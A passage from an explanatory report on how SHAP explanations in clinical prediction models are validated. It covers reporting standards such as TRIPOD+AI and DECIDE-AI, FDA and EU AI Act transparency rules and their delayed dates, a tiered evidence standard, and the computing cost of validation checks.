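> SHAP values describe our model's predictions, not the causes of severe pneumonia. Respiratory rate ranked in the top three in 94% of refitted models, but the order of the other features was unstable. Explanations for individual patients were also unstable, and we advise against using them in care. Doctors considered respiratory rate when deciding on intensive care, which may have increased its importance in the model. All the data came from one hospital, so resampling cannot show whether the results hold at other hospitals. We did not test whether the explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

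*A Configurable Multi-Modal Clinical Time-Series Platform for Predictive Modeling in Cardiology* acknowledges that the platform's developers worked with cardiologists but have not yet evaluated whether its explanations are clinically useful.

### Reporting standards

The main checklist of TRIPOD+AI, one of the best-known standards for clinical prediction models, has 27 items divided into 52 parts (Collins and colleagues). It requires information on data sources, quality checks, missing data, tuning, and performance in key subgroups, as well as enough detail about the full model for others to use it on new patients. No item requires SHAP values or any other post-hoc explanation.

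Item 12e concerns the measures and plots used to evaluate performance, and item 14 concerns fairness, so a SHAP chart satisfies neither. Papers sometimes suggest otherwise, as when Zhang and colleagues write that the two items "require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation".

TRIPOD+AI is a guide to reporting, so a badly designed study can follow it perfectly. PROBAST+AI is the companion tool for judging quality, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. None of these questions concerns explanations, so a study could get the best rating with no explanation or a wrong one. That is reasonable for tools that assess predictions, but citing them does not show that a study's explanations are sound.

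DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, when clinicians first use a system with real patients. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its checklist of 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. The items include the system's intended users and its planned place in care. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, DECIDE-AI addresses safety and human factors, while the related guidelines SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI cover clinical trial protocols and reports, respectively. CONSORT-AI includes an analysis of errors, which would be a good place to report whether explanations helped clinicians notice wrong predictions.

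### Regulation in the United States and the European Union

In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles cover a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, but they do not prescribe SHAP.

A 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA recommended a plain-language description of the software's methods, data and validation. A SHAP chart could be part of that description, but it does not contain the validation results or describe the training data.

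Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the role the AI system played. Neither article mentions SHAP, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that regulators' transparency requirements do not necessarily call for a specific explanation method.

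The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) recently changed the dates. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*:

| High-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's own list (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

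Most high-risk clinical classifiers are classed that way because they are medical devices, so Article 13 will apply to them from August 2028. Systems on the market by then generally don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the systems in Annex III, which include some for emergency triage but not medical devices as such. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text, applies the new dates to the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Article 13 but not Article 86. The right therefore seems to have applied since August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed part, so it is uncertain whether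 anyone can use the right before December 2027.

The requirements for medical devices could change again. Orrick notes that the European Commission can now limit the AI Act where another product law has equivalent requirements for AI. Separately, the European Commission (2025) has proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would also amend the Act's list of product laws.

### A tiered standard, and what the checks cost

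Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that only a minority involved clinicians in validating explanations. They propose three tiers of evidence:

1. The explanation agrees with medical knowledge, and experts have reviewed it. This is the minimum standard.
2. Researchers have measured its effect on decisions, including accuracy, time and confidence.
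3. Researchers have studied it in routine care, including how often clinicians use it and what happens to patients.

The tiers make it harder for a paper to present a favourable expert review as evidence of better decisions. They also give small studies a realistic first goal. But the first tier, the minimum standard, consists of plausibility checks that faulty explanations often pass. The team with 300 patients could probably have passed it with its original model, because doctors would expect lactate to predict severe illness and would not have seen the late timestamps. Tests of the data, fidelity and stability should come before the first tier.

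The computing needed for the full sequence is modest enough for many research groups. If tuning tries 50 combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation, each resample takes 251 model fits and 200 resamples take about 50,000. At one second per fit, that is 14 hours on one processor. The shuffled-outcome test takes about as long. The audit mostly takes staff time, and a group can run the known-answer test in an afternoon.

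Data from a second hospital and experiments with clinicians cost far more. Requiring both in every paper would keep many small groups from publishing and could delay models that would help patients. The amount of validation required should depend on the claim. A team that only describes its own model can stop after the fourth check, provided it has compared the model with a readable one and does not recommend clinical use. A hospital that uses a well-validated model without showing explanations does not need to validate them. If it shows doctors a SHAP chart for every patient, it needs evidence that the chart is correct, stable and useful for the decisions they make.

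A dataset with 60 events is too small to develop a reliable model with 20 features, but it can contribute to the external validation of an existing model, especially if several hospitals pool their results. This may help patients more than developing another model and adding a SHAP chart.
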